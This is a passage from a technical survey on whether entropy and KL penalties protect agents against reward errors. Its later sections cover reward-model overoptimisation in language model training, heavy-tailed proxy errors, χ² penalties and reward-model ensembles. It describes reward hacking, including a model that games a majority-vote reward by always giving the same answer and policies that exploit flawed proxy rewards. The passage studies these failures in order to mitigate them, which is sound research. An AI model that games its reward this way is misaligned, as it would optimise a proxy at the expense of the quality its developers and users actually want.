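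A smaller experiment did use independent rewards. The designer supplies a list of possible reward functions, and the method looks for a training reward r* that satisfies Σₐ exp(r*(a) − r'(a)) ≤ 1 for every r' on the list. The maximum-entropy objective for r* is then a lower bound on the worst-case return. On ten problems with five actions and five random reward functions, the method reached 91% of the best possible worst-case reward, compared with 60% for choosing actions uniformly and 56% for taking the action with the highest minimum reward. For a list this short, the linear programme for reward-robust MDPs would give the exact answer.

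### Why the adversary seems to raise every reward

In the running example, with nominal rewards of 1.1 and 0.8 and β = 1, the maximum-entropy agent takes the first action with probability 0.574. In the worst case, the adversary raises both rewards to 1.654, which is the value of both 1.1 − log 0.574 and 0.8 − log 0.426.

No reward in this set is lower than its nominal value. With ε = 0 the constraint is Σₐ exp(βΔr(a)) ≤ 1, and since every term in the sum is positive, every Δr(a) must be negative. At Δr = 0 the sum is 2, so the set does not even contain the nominal reward. Brekelmans and colleagues object that such an agent is robust only to increases in reward, whereas a designer usually worries about rewards that are too high. (With continuous actions a probability density can exceed 1, in which case the worst reward can be below the nominal one.)

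The set also shrinks as the entropy bonus gets heavier. To raise both rewards by the same amount, the adversary has to add at least (log 2)/β, which is 0.07 at β = 10 and 6.93 at β = 0.1. In an appendix, Eysenbach and Levine concluded that a heavier bonus makes the policy less robust to changes in reward, which they found somewhat surprising. That conclusion also fits poorly with their displaced-puck test, where only the heaviest bonus helped. When they instead fixed one perturbed reward and compared the sets that contain it, a heavier bonus gave a larger set.

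Brekelmans and colleagues resolve this by measuring divergence from a uniform reference policy. In a state with |A| actions, this only subtracts the constant (log |A|)/β from the entropy bonus, so the best policy stays the same. But it lowers the guarantee and every reward in the set by that amount. The constraint becomes Σₐ exp(βΔr(a)) ≤ |A|, which the nominal reward satisfies. The set now grows with the penalty's weight.

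| β | Probability of first action | Both worst rewards, entropy bonus | Both worst rewards, KL from uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.507 | 7.883 | 0.951 |
| 1 | 0.574 | 1.654 | 0.961 |
| 10 | 0.953 | 1.105 | 1.036 |

Both guarantees are correct, and each follows from the other by a shift of (log 2)/β. Adding a constant to every reward is a simple case of the potential-based shaping that Liu and colleagues use to group rewards, so the two sets rank policies in the same ways. A budget of (log |A|)/β per step in Eysenbach and Levine's constraint has the same effect as the uniform reference. The KL version is more useful in practice because it gives a return the agent can count on even if some of its rewards are too high.

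An entropy bonus and a KL penalty give the same best policy only if every state has the same number of actions. The hallway robot has two actions in the hallway but one in the kitchen, so an entropy bonus rewards it for staying in the hallway. At β = 1, it leaves with probability 0.48 at each step under the entropy bonus and 0.60 under the KL penalty. A similar difference can arise when the agent can end an episode early, because an entropy bonus rewards extra steps and a KL penalty discourages them.

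### Spreading visits over states

Ashlag and colleagues (2025) were interested in changes that affect a whole region at once, such as a wall across a corridor, so they studied a bonus for the entropy of the state distribution, which favours using several routes.

With S states, the guaranteed return under this bonus is

⟨μ, r⟩ + (1/β) [ H(μ(s)) − log S ] − ε

where H(μ(s)) is the entropy of the state distribution. The worst reward is lower than the nominal one by (1/β) log[S μ(s)] + ε on average in state s. With 100 states and ε = 0, a state where the agent spends a tenth of its time loses 2.3/β, and a state where it spends a hundredth loses nothing.

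Ashlag and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the return when transitions change. The bound combines the average log reward with the state entropy, and it covers new transitions that reduce the time spent in each state by only a limited amount. Adding a bonus for random actions at the same weight weakens the bound without changing the set of transitions it covers. They do not claim that the bound is tight, and random actions often helped in their experiments.

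The experiments tested three kinds of change on an 8 × 8 grid in which the agent had learned to walk from one corner to the opposite one. Each method used the largest bonus weight that reduced performance in the original grid by less than 5%, with 25 agents trained per method.

- When a large wall blocked part of the grid, the state-entropy agents did significantly better than agents with a bonus for random actions or with no bonus.
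- When they scattered small obstacles evenly, both bonuses helped, and the one for random actions had a slight advantage.
- When they moved the goal, random actions helped somewhat and state entropy helped more, especially if the new goal was far from the old one.

State entropy also gave the best results when a wall stood between the puck and the goal in the pushing task. Increasing the bonus improved success there until the benefit levelled off. The state-entropy agents also received some bonus for random actions to keep training stable, so the experiments measure the benefit of adding state entropy to that random-action bonus.

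The theory explains only part of these results. A wall makes some squares impossible to visit, and the bound on transitions excludes any change that cuts the time in a visited state to zero. The grid's reward is also zero everywhere except at the goal, so the average log reward is minus infinity and the bound guarantees only a return of zero. Moving the goal is closer to what the reward theorem covers, but it too needs extra budget ε, because the exponential in the constraint gives more weight to the fall in reward at the old goal than to an equal rise at the new one.

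Ashlag and colleagues prove two limits that apply to every entropy bonus. First, no bonus that depends only on the policy and the nominal transitions can equal the loss from the worst-case transitions. If every state gives the same reward, changing the transitions does not reduce the return, so the bonus would have to be zero for every policy. Derman and colleagues' penalty for uncertain transitions avoids this problem because it depends on the agent's value function.

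Second, entropy can greatly increase the risk of a bad outcome. Suppose a safe action always returns 1, and a risky one returns 2 with probability 0.99 and −99 otherwise, for an average of 0.99. An ordinary agent takes the safe action. With β = 1, a maximum-entropy agent takes the risky one almost half the time, and its average return in the worst 1% of cases is about −49. Ashlag and colleagues show that the harm can be arbitrarily large at any entropy weight.

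State entropy is also difficult to estimate. The usual method measures the distance from each visited state to its near neighbours in the data, and in the paper's analysis its error shrinks as n^(−1/D) for n runs and D state features. With six features, halving the error takes 64 times as many runs, whereas halving the error in an estimate of the return takes four times as many. If the agent estimates the entropy from a single run, it may learn to take one long, winding path through many states, which is no more robust than one short path.

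In the pushing task, state entropy could do worse than a bonus for random actions when the agent used only a few runs per estimate. Performance in the original environment hardly changed with the number of runs, so a designer would have to test the agent in altered environments to notice the problem.

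## What the equivalence guarantees and what it leaves out

A designer who wants to know in advance whether a penalty covers a particular mistake needs a set of rewards that stays fixed while the agent learns. An ordinary uncertainty set is fixed, because the designer specifies it before the agent looks for the best policy against it. But some derivations of the entropy and KL penalties use sets that change with the policy, and the designer can learn much less from these about which mistakes the penalty covers.

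### Sets that change with the policy

Derman and colleagues recover the standard penalties by giving each action its own interval of possible rewards. For a KL penalty with β = 1, the true reward of action a can be anything from r(a) − log[π(a)/π₀(a)] upwards. In the worst case, every action's reward is at the lower end of its interval, and averaging these rewards over the policy's actions gives the expected nominal reward minus the KL divergence. The lower end is r(a) − log π(a) for an entropy bonus and r(a) + (1 − π(a))/2 for the Tsallis entropy, which corresponds to the penalty ½(‖π‖² − 1).

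Each interval depends on the policy's own action probabilities, so each policy has a different set of possible rewards. In the running example, the nominal rewards are 1.1 and 0.8 and the reference policy is uniform. For the uniform policy itself, the rewards are at least 1.1 and 0.8. The best regularised policy takes the first action with probability 0.574, and its rewards are at least 0.961 for both actions. Its set excludes the nominal rewards, since the second action's nominal reward is only 0.8. The same is true of every policy that differs from the reference, because it takes some action less often than the reference does, and the interval for that action starts above its nominal reward.

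Fixed intervals could not have produced these penalties. Their worst case reduces the agent's return by an amount linear in the action probabilities, whereas entropy and KL are curved functions of those probabilities. An agent facing fixed intervals also never gains by randomising, but an agent with an entropy bonus always randomises. Derman and colleagues point out that this does not contradict the equivalence, because their intervals change with the policy.

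As shown earlier, the conjugate gives a fixed set for the KL penalty by letting the errors in one state depend on each other. An exact solver gets the same answer from the fixed set and the moving intervals. Derman and colleagues warn that the fixed set is larger, so an approximate solver may choose a more cautious policy with it.

The KL set used by Liu and colleagues also depends on the policy, but more mildly, because they average the constraint over the states the policy visits. Suppose both hallway rewards are 0.1 higher than their nominal values, and the reward for kitchen work is 0.2 lower. A robot that tosses a coin spends two thirds of its time in the hallway, so the changes average out to zero and the set for its policy includes this reward. A robot that goes straight to the kitchen spends half its time in the hallway, so the average fall is 0.05 and the set for its policy excludes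 the same reward. Brekelmans and colleagues avoid this dependence by applying the constraint in each state separately.

### A fixed set for any convex penalty

The KL penalty is not a special case. Every convex penalty that meets the usual continuity condition has a fixed set of errors, and the proof is short. Let Ω(π) be the penalty on the action probabilities in one state, with its weight included, and take the conjugate over probability distributions only:

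Ω*(y) = max over π of ⟨π, y⟩ − Ω(π)

Probabilities sum to 1, so adding a constant c to every entry of y raises ⟨π, y⟩ by c for every policy π, and therefore Ω*(y + c) = Ω*(y) + c. Let D be the set of all errors Δr for which Ω*(Δr) ≤ 0.

No error in D costs a policy more than its penalty, since the definition of the conjugate gives

⟨π, Δr⟩ ≤ Ω(π) + Ω*(Δr) ≤ Ω(π)

Some errors in D lower the policy's expected reward by Ω(π), or by an amount arbitrarily close to it. To see this, take any vector y and subtract Ω*(y) from each entry. The conjugate of the new vector is zero, so the vector is in D, and it lowers the policy's expected reward by ⟨π, y⟩ − Ω*(y). The supremum of this amount over all y is Ω(π), because the conjugate of Ω* is Ω. The support function of D therefore equals the penalty for every policy, and D does not depend on the policy.

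In an MDP, the argument can be applied to each state in turn. If the penalty is on the occupancy measure, whose entries also add up to 1, the argument can be applied once to the whole measure.

The proof also shows when the set D contains the nominal reward, which corresponds to the error Δr = 0. Since Ω*(0) is minus the smallest value of Ω, D contains this point only if the penalty is never negative. A KL penalty meets this condition, but an entropy bonus is a negative penalty, so its set excludes the nominal reward.

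D is also the largest set with this guarantee. If Ω*(Δr) is positive, some policy loses more than its penalty under that error.

The result depends on taking the conjugate over probability distributions. If Ω(x) = ½‖x‖² and the conjugate is instead taken over all vectors, then Ω*(Δr) is ½‖Δr‖², and the condition Ω*(Δr) ≤ ε describes a ball of radius √(2ε). The support function of that ball is √(2ε)‖π‖, which is never more than ½‖π‖² + ε and usually less. Liu and colleagues prove an inequality of this kind for general penalties, and equality for entropy and KL.

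### What the agent can count on

For any reward in the KL set, the agent's return is at least the value of the regularised objective, which is 0.961 in the running example with β = 1.

A reference policy that tosses a fair coin has a floor of 0.95, equal to its nominal return, and training with the KL penalty raises that floor by only 0.011. An agent that always takes the first action has a nominal reward of 1.1 but a floor of 1.1 − log 2 = 0.407. Most of the KL-trained policy's guaranteed improvement over this agent therefore comes from staying near the reference policy.

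The floor holds only if the adversary must raise some rewards when it lowers others. Near the worst reward, it must raise the second reward by 1.35 times as much as it lowers the first. This is the ratio of the agent's action probabilities, 0.574/0.426, so small changes at this rate leave the agent's expected reward unchanged.

Suppose the true first reward is 0.5 lower than the agent assumes and the second is correct. The constraint requires 0.5 exp(Δr(1)) + 0.5 exp(Δr(2)) to be at most 1, but here it is 0.5 × 1.649 + 0.5 = 1.324. The true reward is therefore outside the set, so the guarantee of 0.961 does not apply. The agent earns 0.574 × 0.6 + 0.426 × 0.8 = 0.685, whereas it would earn 0.7 by choosing between the actions with equal probability and 0.8 by always taking the second.

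One can enlarge the set to include this error by adding a budget ε, as Ashlag and colleagues do. The budget needed in a state is

ε = (1/β) log Σₐ π₀(a) exp(βΔr(a))

which is log 1.324 = 0.281 here. The floor falls to 0.961 − 0.281 = 0.680, slightly below what the agent earns. With a very heavy penalty, the required budget approaches the average error under the reference policy, which is 0.25. With a very light one it approaches the largest error, 0.5. If all the actions in a state are overrated by the same amount, the required budget is that full amount at any β. In an MDP, the floor falls by the average of these budgets over the agent's visits.

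This calculation has limited practical use. The designer must know a particular error to compute its ε, and could then compute the exact loss ⟨μ, Δr⟩ without using the penalty.

### The penalty weight as an error estimate

Knowing the size of the likely errors is not enough to tell whether a heavier penalty makes the agent safer. The table shows what agents trained with different KL penalties earn in the running example when one or both rewards are 0.5 too high.

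| β | Probability of first action | First reward too high | Second reward too high | Both too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1 | 0.600 | 1.100 | 0.600 |
| 10 | 0.953 | 0.609 | 1.062 | 0.586 |
| 1 | 0.574 | 0.685 | 0.760 | 0.472 |
| 0.1 | 0.507 | 0.699 | 0.706 | 0.452 |

A heavier penalty helps if the designer overrated only the first action. If the designer overrated the second action, or both, the penalty moves the agent away from the better action and lowers the agent's reward. The weight and the reference policy are the same in all three cases, and neither contains information about which case is more likely.

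A KL penalty with β chosen to match an explicit uncertainty set in one state can fail to match it in another. With a Euclidean ball of radius 0.5, the robust agent takes the first action with probability 0.73, and a KL penalty with β ≈ 3.4 gives the same policy. In another state, with nominal rewards of 1.4 and 0.8, the gap of 0.6 is larger than the radius, so the robust agent always takes the first action, while the KL agent with the same β takes it with probability 0.88.

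Designers usually choose the weight for other reasons, such as exploration or stable training, and a weight chosen in this way is not an estimate of the reward error. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, for example, the KL weight 1/β was 0.1 or 0.2, depending on the task. It stayed the same when they increased the average error in some training rewards from 0 to 3 or more per step. In a problem with ten equally likely reference actions, a weight of 0.2 lets the adversary lower a single reward by at most 0.2 × log 10 = 0.46. A fall of 3 would require a weight above 1.3. (Their robots choose from a continuous range of actions, so this comparison gives only a sense of scale.)

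The units of the reward matter too. If a designer multiplies all rewards by ten and leaves β unchanged, the set covers errors only a tenth as large relative to the rewards. If the penalty shrinks to zero during training, as entropy bonuses often do, the adversary can eventually no longer lower any reward, and the final policy has no protection against overrated actions.

A designer can build some knowledge of the errors into the penalty. The reference policy can give a low probability to actions with doubtful rewards, which lets the adversary lower those rewards further. Derman and colleagues also allow a different penalty in each state. But neither option can account for the fact that the reward for kitchen work comes from three readings and the reward for waiting from three thousand. The kitchen has only one action, so no penalty on action probabilities can affect what the robot does there.

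Regularisation can also give little protection against errors in feature weights. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as speed and power consumption, and the designer's weights are wrong by a vector Δw with a Euclidean norm of at most α. A policy with average features φ̄ then loses Δw·φ̄, and its worst loss is α‖φ̄‖. This loss grows with the agent's use of the features, regardless of how random its actions are. If the designer overrated speed, every fast action loses value in every state, and a KL penalty towards a reference policy that also moves fast gives little protection.

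### Rewards that rank policies identically

The size of a reward set is also a poor guide to the protection it gives, because many of its rewards may differ only by potential-based shaping and so rank policies identically. Liu and colleagues prove that any set containing a small ball around some reward has this redundancy, and nearly every commonly used set contains such a ball.

The first theorem behind the November 2026 method states that keeping one representative from each group of equivalent rewards leaves every policy's worst-case return unchanged, so the best robust policy is also unchanged. The theorem requires the shaping function Φ to be zero in the starting state. In a problem with a single state, this condition rules out all shaping unless a separate starting state is added whose reward can absorb the change.

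The smaller set therefore helps an adversary that searches with noisy estimates, but not an exact solver. The ideal direction for lowering the agent's return is proportional to the occupancy measure μ. The flow constraints imply that ⟨μ, γΦ(s') − Φ(s)⟩ is zero when Φ is zero at the start. An exact step thus has no component along these shaping directions, but a step estimated from a limited number of runs does.

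Liu and colleagues tested this in a small grid where the agent earned 1 for reaching the opposite corner and lost 0.01 per step. The adversary could change all the rewards within a Euclidean ball of radius 5, and took 20 search steps for each update of the policy. When it searched the full set, a substantial part of its movement was along shaping directions throughout training. When it searched only the representatives, this part was close to zero, and after 300 updates the agent had a much higher worst-case return than with the full search. However, the worst error in a Euclidean ball has a closed form, proportional to μ, so a designer who can compute occupancies in such a grid does not need to search for it.

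The method should help more when the set has no convenient formula. In another illustration, the values of two rewards lie in a thin diagonal band, where the difference between them varies by only 0.02. Covering the band to an accuracy of 0.001 takes about 16,000 trials, but covering the differences takes 20. This saving applies to a search over rankings of policies. Finding the lowest return still requires searching along the band, because moving along it changes every policy's return.

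### Shaping-aware training on larger tasks

For larger tasks, Liu and colleagues do not search for a worst reward at all. They use the link between robustness and regularisation, and repeat three steps:

1. Collect runs with the current policy.
2. Train a neural network Φ to find the shaped version of the reward that is smallest according to the penalty's conjugate.
3. Replace the rewards in the data with this version, and update the policy using PPO with the usual entropy or KL term.

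For entropy and KL penalties, the shaped reward minus the penalty provably equals the worst-case return over the representatives, apart from the budget ε. For other penalties, it is provably a lower bound on that return.

They compared this method with the same regularised training on the original reward, using five simulated robot tasks, two Atari games and a task in which a robot hand turns a pen. With unaltered rewards, the average return over the eight tasks was 17.6% higher for the entropy version and 39.0% higher for the KL version. These averages combine raw scores on very different scales. The pen task and HalfCheetah, where the return more than doubled, account for over two thirds of the total gain with KL. The average of the individual tasks' percentage gains is about 18% for entropy and 34% for KL. The method improved the mean return on every task, and training took roughly 10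 to 25% longer.

These gains are little evidence of robustness. Shaping with Φ = 0 at the start leaves every policy's return unchanged, so the new objective has the same best policy as the old one. These runs also had no adversary that could waste its steps. The improvement must come from PPO learning better from the shaped rewards in the time available. Faster learning is a common reason for using shaping.

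Liu and colleagues then altered the training rewards of four walking and running robots and measured returns under the original reward. They added a random amount to any reward that was 0 or less, as Husain and colleagues had done with HalfCheetah, so that the robots could be rewarded for moving backwards. The table gives the returns when this amount averaged 3.

| Task | Entropy | Entropy, shaping-aware | KL | KL, shaping-aware |
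|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,187 | 2,288 | 1,519 | 2,638 |
| Walker2d | −260 | −188 | 525 | 734 |
| HalfCheetah | −314 | −138 | −129 | −110 |
| Humanoid | 379 | 446 | 326 | 366 |

Performance on Hopper improved a great deal. On HalfCheetah, and on Walker2d with entropy, the shaping-aware robots lost less but still ended with negative returns. As in the earlier test, the alteration only raised rewards. The true reward is therefore outside the KL set unless the designer adds a budget, and the theorem does not explain the gains.

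In a separate test with Reacher, a robot arm that has to touch a target, the agents trained normally and the target was then moved by 0.1. In the entropy version, the shaping-aware agent scored −5.85 and the ordinary one −6.05, a difference much smaller than the uncertainty in either score.

To check that the benefit came from removing the shaping, they put it back in stages on Walker2d. The return fell from −188 to −197, −207, −252 and finally −260, the result with the original reward. An untrained network for Φ gave −226, with a wide margin of error. This is good evidence that the particular choice of shaping matters, but it does not separate the effect of removing redundancy from the ordinary benefit of a well-shaped reward, because both involve the same change to the training data. A simpler rule that minimises the squared shaped reward did nearly as well on Walker2d and slightly better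 on Humanoid with entropy.

The convergence proof does not generally cover the neural networks used in the method. It treats Φ as changing quickly and the policy slowly, so that Φ stays near its best value for the current policy. It also assumes that the loss for Φ is strongly convex in Φ's parameters. This can hold if Φ is a table or a linear function of features, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it does not generally hold for neural networks. They add a small penalty on the size of the parameters, which may stabilise training but does not make the loss convex.

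The paper also bounds the error from learning Φ with N runs. The bound shrinks as N^(−1/4), ignoring logarithms, so halving it takes 16 times as many runs. It also grows with the number of parameters. The network used has more than 65,000, while the agent takes only 2,048 steps between updates, so the bound can guarantee very little in these experiments.

The printed loss for Φ compares many sampled actions at each step but uses the next state the agent actually reached for all of them. The shaping term is therefore the same for every sampled action and moves outside the logarithm. Over a discounted run, these terms cancel except for Φ at the start and a discounted Φ at the end. If the code follows this formula, the data hardly constrain Φ at the states in between. Training clearly had some effect, since on Hopper with entropy the trained network scored 2,288 and an untrained one 1,252, but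 the formula does not explain what the network learned. The number of sampled actions also mattered, and with only four per state on Hopper the method did worse than ordinary regularised training.

Rewards can also be equivalent in ways other than shaping. Liu and colleagues list some that their method does not remove, such as differences in reward on transitions that never occur and multiplication by a positive constant. Differences in scale would be hard to remove from a worst-case problem. Halving every reward preserves the ranking of policies but also halves their returns, so the choice of scale for each set of equivalent rewards would change which reward counts as the worst.

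## Reward-model error in language model training

The robots in these tests learned from rewards that researchers had altered on purpose. A language model's reward is often wrong without any tampering, because the reward model, a neural network, learns it from annotators' choices between pairs of responses to the same prompt. Most developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which an annotator prefers response y to response y' with probability

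exp r(x, y) / [ exp r(x, y) + exp r(x, y') ]

where x is the prompt. If the responses have rewards of 1.1 and 0.8, annotators choose the first 57.4% of the time. Adding the same number to both rewards leaves this probability unchanged, so the data reveal only differences in reward.

Developers then train the language model to maximise the learned reward minus (1/β) KL(π‖π₀), where the reference π₀ is usually the model before this stage. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains, the reward model normally scores the finished response, while the penalty applies to each token (the word or word fragment produced at each step). The token penalties add up to the log ratio for the whole response, so one can treat a response as a single action and a prompt as a state. The best policy is again proportional to π₀ exp(βr).

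### Overoptimisation

If training continues for long enough, true quality often falls while the learned reward keeps rising. Human judgements are too expensive for measuring this precisely, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the annotators with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, from which smaller proxy models learned. They then trained language models against each proxy, mostly with no KL penalty, and tracked the gold reward. Writing d for the square root of KL(π‖π₀), they found that the gold reward followed

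d (a − b log d)

with constants a and b fitted to the data. This rises until d = exp(a/b − 1) and then falls. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the peak came later and was higher. More preference data also helped, though *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the amount of data.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found that adding a KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold reward at a given distance from the reference policy. The penalty only made training settle at a smaller distance, much as stopping early would have done. The paper warns that this result might depend on its training settings.

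Later measurements agree with the main findings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar rise and fall in methods that fit the language model to preferences without a separate reward model. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against a 14-billion-parameter judge and evaluated it with a much larger one. It tested KL weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and found similar reward hacking at every weight when using the larger judge.

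*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that a KL penalty limits how far the model can move from the reference model but does not correct the reward. Even a small move can be enough to exploit a flawed reward. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) considers training without an answer key, where the model is rewarded if its final answer matches the most common one among its own attempts. The model can earn this reward every time by always giving the same answer. If the reference model gives that answer 10% of the time, this change adds log 10 ≈ 2.3 to the KL divergence, however long the reasoning before the answer. Changing the reasoning as well would increase the divergence at many more tokens.

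### Heavy-tailed errors

For some reward errors, no KL penalty is heavy enough to stop a policy from exploiting the error. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true quality of a response and X is the error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than every exponential e^(−at) with a > 0. They prove that if the proxy rewards of the reference model's responses are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any M and any ε > 0 some policy has an average proxy reward above M and a KL divergence from the reference model below ε. If V is light-tailed, its average under these policies approaches the reference model's average as ε shrinks, so the proxy reward can grow without limit while true quality does not improve.

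To construct such a policy, one picks a high threshold t and raises the total probability of responses that score above it to c/t. Each of them scores more than t, so together they add roughly c or more to the average. The KL divergence is at most about

−(c/t) log Pr(U > t)

which goes to zero for a heavy tail, because −log Pr(U > t) grows more slowly than t.

Suppose that Pr(U > t) is 1/t³ and c is 10. With t = 1,000, the policy gives an extreme response 1% of the time, which raises the average reward by about 15 at a KL divergence of 0.15. With t = 100,000, it gives one once in 10,000 responses, and the average reward rises by the same amount at a KL divergence of only 0.0024. If the tail were exponential, with Pr(U > t) = e^(−t), a gain of about 10 would require a KL divergence of about 10 at either threshold.

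Including an error Δr in the set of rewards that a KL penalty protects against requires an extra budget of (1/β) log Σ π₀ exp(βΔr). For a heavy-tailed error, this is infinite at every β.

The theorem applies to language models because adding a token has a predictable effect on the text and the reward depends only on the finished response. But it proves only that bad policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely increase both the reward and the divergence, and true quality might then improve. A bounded reward prevents the problem, though clipping can create new errors. For instance, a stock-trading agent with clipped profits would have no reason to avoid very large losses.

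They also state that if the reward error X and true quality V are light-tailed and independent, and V has no upper limit, true quality grows without bound as the penalty weight shrinks. The last step of the printed proof assumes the conclusion, but independence gives a shorter argument. The best policy reweights responses by exp(βU) = exp(βX) exp(βV), and under independence the first factor doesn't affect the distribution of V. The policy therefore reaches the same true quality as it would without reward error.

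Independence is a strong assumption. In one of their examples, V is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when V lies between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. The proxy is correct on average at every level of quality. Yet nearly all the highest proxy scores belong to middling responses with large errors, so selecting for ever higher scores never raises the average quality above 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but it is 1, because the better of the middling responses need a smaller error to pass the threshold.)

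Kwa and colleagues tested whether two real reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha, produce heavy-tailed rewards. Scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked approximately normal. Scores for random tokens were light-tailed for the first model and ambiguous for Starling. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that produced the best one 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and a light-tailed reward suggests but does not prove that its error is light-tailed.

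If the errors are light-tailed, something else must explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on quality, so that a response with a large error also tends to have features people dislike.

### Chi-squared penalties and coverage

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, accept that a KL penalty is too weak and propose a stronger one. A reward model is most reliable on responses like those in its training data, which in their setting come from the reference model. Let Δr be its error and ε the root-mean-square size of that error on the reference model's responses. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error on the responses of a policy π is

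Σ π Δr = Σ π₀ (π/π₀) Δr ≤ ε √( Σ π²/π₀ )

The sum under the root is the coverage coefficient C of the policy. It equals 1 for the reference policy and grows as π puts more probability on responses that are rare in the data. If a policy produces only 1% of the reference model's responses, in their original proportions, C is 100. A typical error of 0.1 can then become an average error of 1, which happens if the reward model overrates exactly those responses by 1 and is right about all the others. The KL divergence of this policy is only log 100 ≈ 4.6, because KL averages the logarithm of π/π₀, while C averages the ratio itself.

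The right-hand side above is the support function of a weighted Euclidean ball, so a designer who knew ε could subtract ε√C and solve a reward-robust problem. Huang and colleagues instead penalise the χ² divergence, (C − 1)/2, which is the α-divergence from earlier with α = 2. For any β,

ε√C ≤ C/(2β) + βε²/2

so a χ² penalty of weight 1/β covers every error in the ball, apart from terms that are the same for every policy.

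χPO builds a χ² penalty into direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that fits a language model to preferences without training a reward model first. For the best policy under a KL penalty, the reward is (1/β) log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, which leaves DPO with a loss in terms of the policy alone. χPO replaces log(π/π₀) with π/π₀ + log(π/π₀) and clips extreme values. It keeps the logarithm because a pure χ² penalty can reduce some probabilities to zero, where the formula for the reward no longer holds.

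This small change greatly limits how much more likely training can make a response. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a penalty weight of 0.05, the best policy under a KL penalty alone can make a response almost 500 million times as likely as it was before training. With the combined penalty, the limit is around 20 times.

In an example from the paper, the reference model gives a decent response, worth 0.5, half the time. Two rare responses, one worth 1 and the other 0, each have a probability of 1 in 2,000. All remaining responses are worth 0. With 1,000 comparisons, there is about a 14% chance that neither rare response appears in the data, and the reward model may then confuse the two. If it does, at a penalty weight of 0.05, the KL-regularised model gives the worthless rare response 96% of the time, and the χPO model gives it 0.5% of the time. Raising the KL weight to 0.145 would reduce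 the KL-regularised model's rate to 3%, but Huang and colleagues have a more elaborate example in which KL regularisation fails at every weight.

Their guarantee compares the trained model with any other policy π*. With n comparisons and a suitable penalty weight, the shortfall in true reward is, with probability 1 − δ, at most of order

V e^(2R) √( C* log(|Π|/δ) / n )

where C* is the coverage coefficient of π*, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, R is the largest possible reward, and V limits the differences between rewards that the candidates imply. The model is therefore nearly as good as any policy that the data cover well. For DPO, the corresponding bound depends on the worst-covered policy among all the candidates.

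The result assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is correct and that the candidates include the best regularised policy. The bound grows exponentially with R, and the best weight depends on C*, which a developer rarely knows. The result also does not cover cases where annotators consistently favour a bad feature, such as needless length, because the reward model would then be wrong on the reference model's own responses.

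Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on summarising online posts, using a model with 1 billion parameters. The table shows how often GPT-4o rated each model's summary above a baseline, after training for one or four passes through the data.

| Penalty weight | Passes | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

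At the standard setting in the first row, the difference is well within the margin of error. χPO helps when the penalty is too light or training goes on too long. However, χPO adds a term to the penalty, which makes it heavier at the same nominal weight, so the lower rows partly compare a strong penalty with a weak one.

### Pessimism over several reward models

A developer can also train several reward models and train the language model to score well on all of them, instead of relying on a penalty. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. One of their objectives gives each response the lowest of its five scores, so the inner minimisation is a comparison of five numbers. Another subtracts λ times the variance of the scores from their mean. Both require running all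 five reward models.

Taking the minimum across reward models separately for each response is the rectangular approach, and it is over-cautious here too. Suppose one reward model scores two responses 1 and 0.2, and another scores them 0.2 and 1. The minimum is 0.2 for both responses, but a policy that gives each one half the time earns 0.6 under either model.

Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold model and mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons to imitate disagreement between annotators. When the language model generated up to 12,500 responses per prompt and kept the one with the highest score, neither pessimistic objective led to overoptimisation, and the final gold reward was up to about 75% higher than with a single reward model. In reinforcement learning with PPO, pessimism reduced overoptimisation but needed a KL penalty of weight 0.01 to eliminate it. A single reward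 model needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered performance considerably. This is among the most direct comparisons between an explicit adversary and a penalty, and using both gave the best result.

Ensembles of reward models help only if their members make different mistakes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds generalised better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Some reward hacking remained with both kinds, because all the members had similar errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that when the members share a bias, adding more of them leads to the policy that is best for the biased average. This is a reason for caution about ensembles designed to use less compute, such as the one in *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*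 (2024), where three small output layers share one network. It reduced overoptimisation in the paper's tests, but an error in the shared network affects all three scores.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives these objectives from one formula. An adversary changes the probabilities p of the different reward models and pays a KL penalty for doing so, which gives each response the score

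−(1/β) log E_p[ exp(−βr) ]

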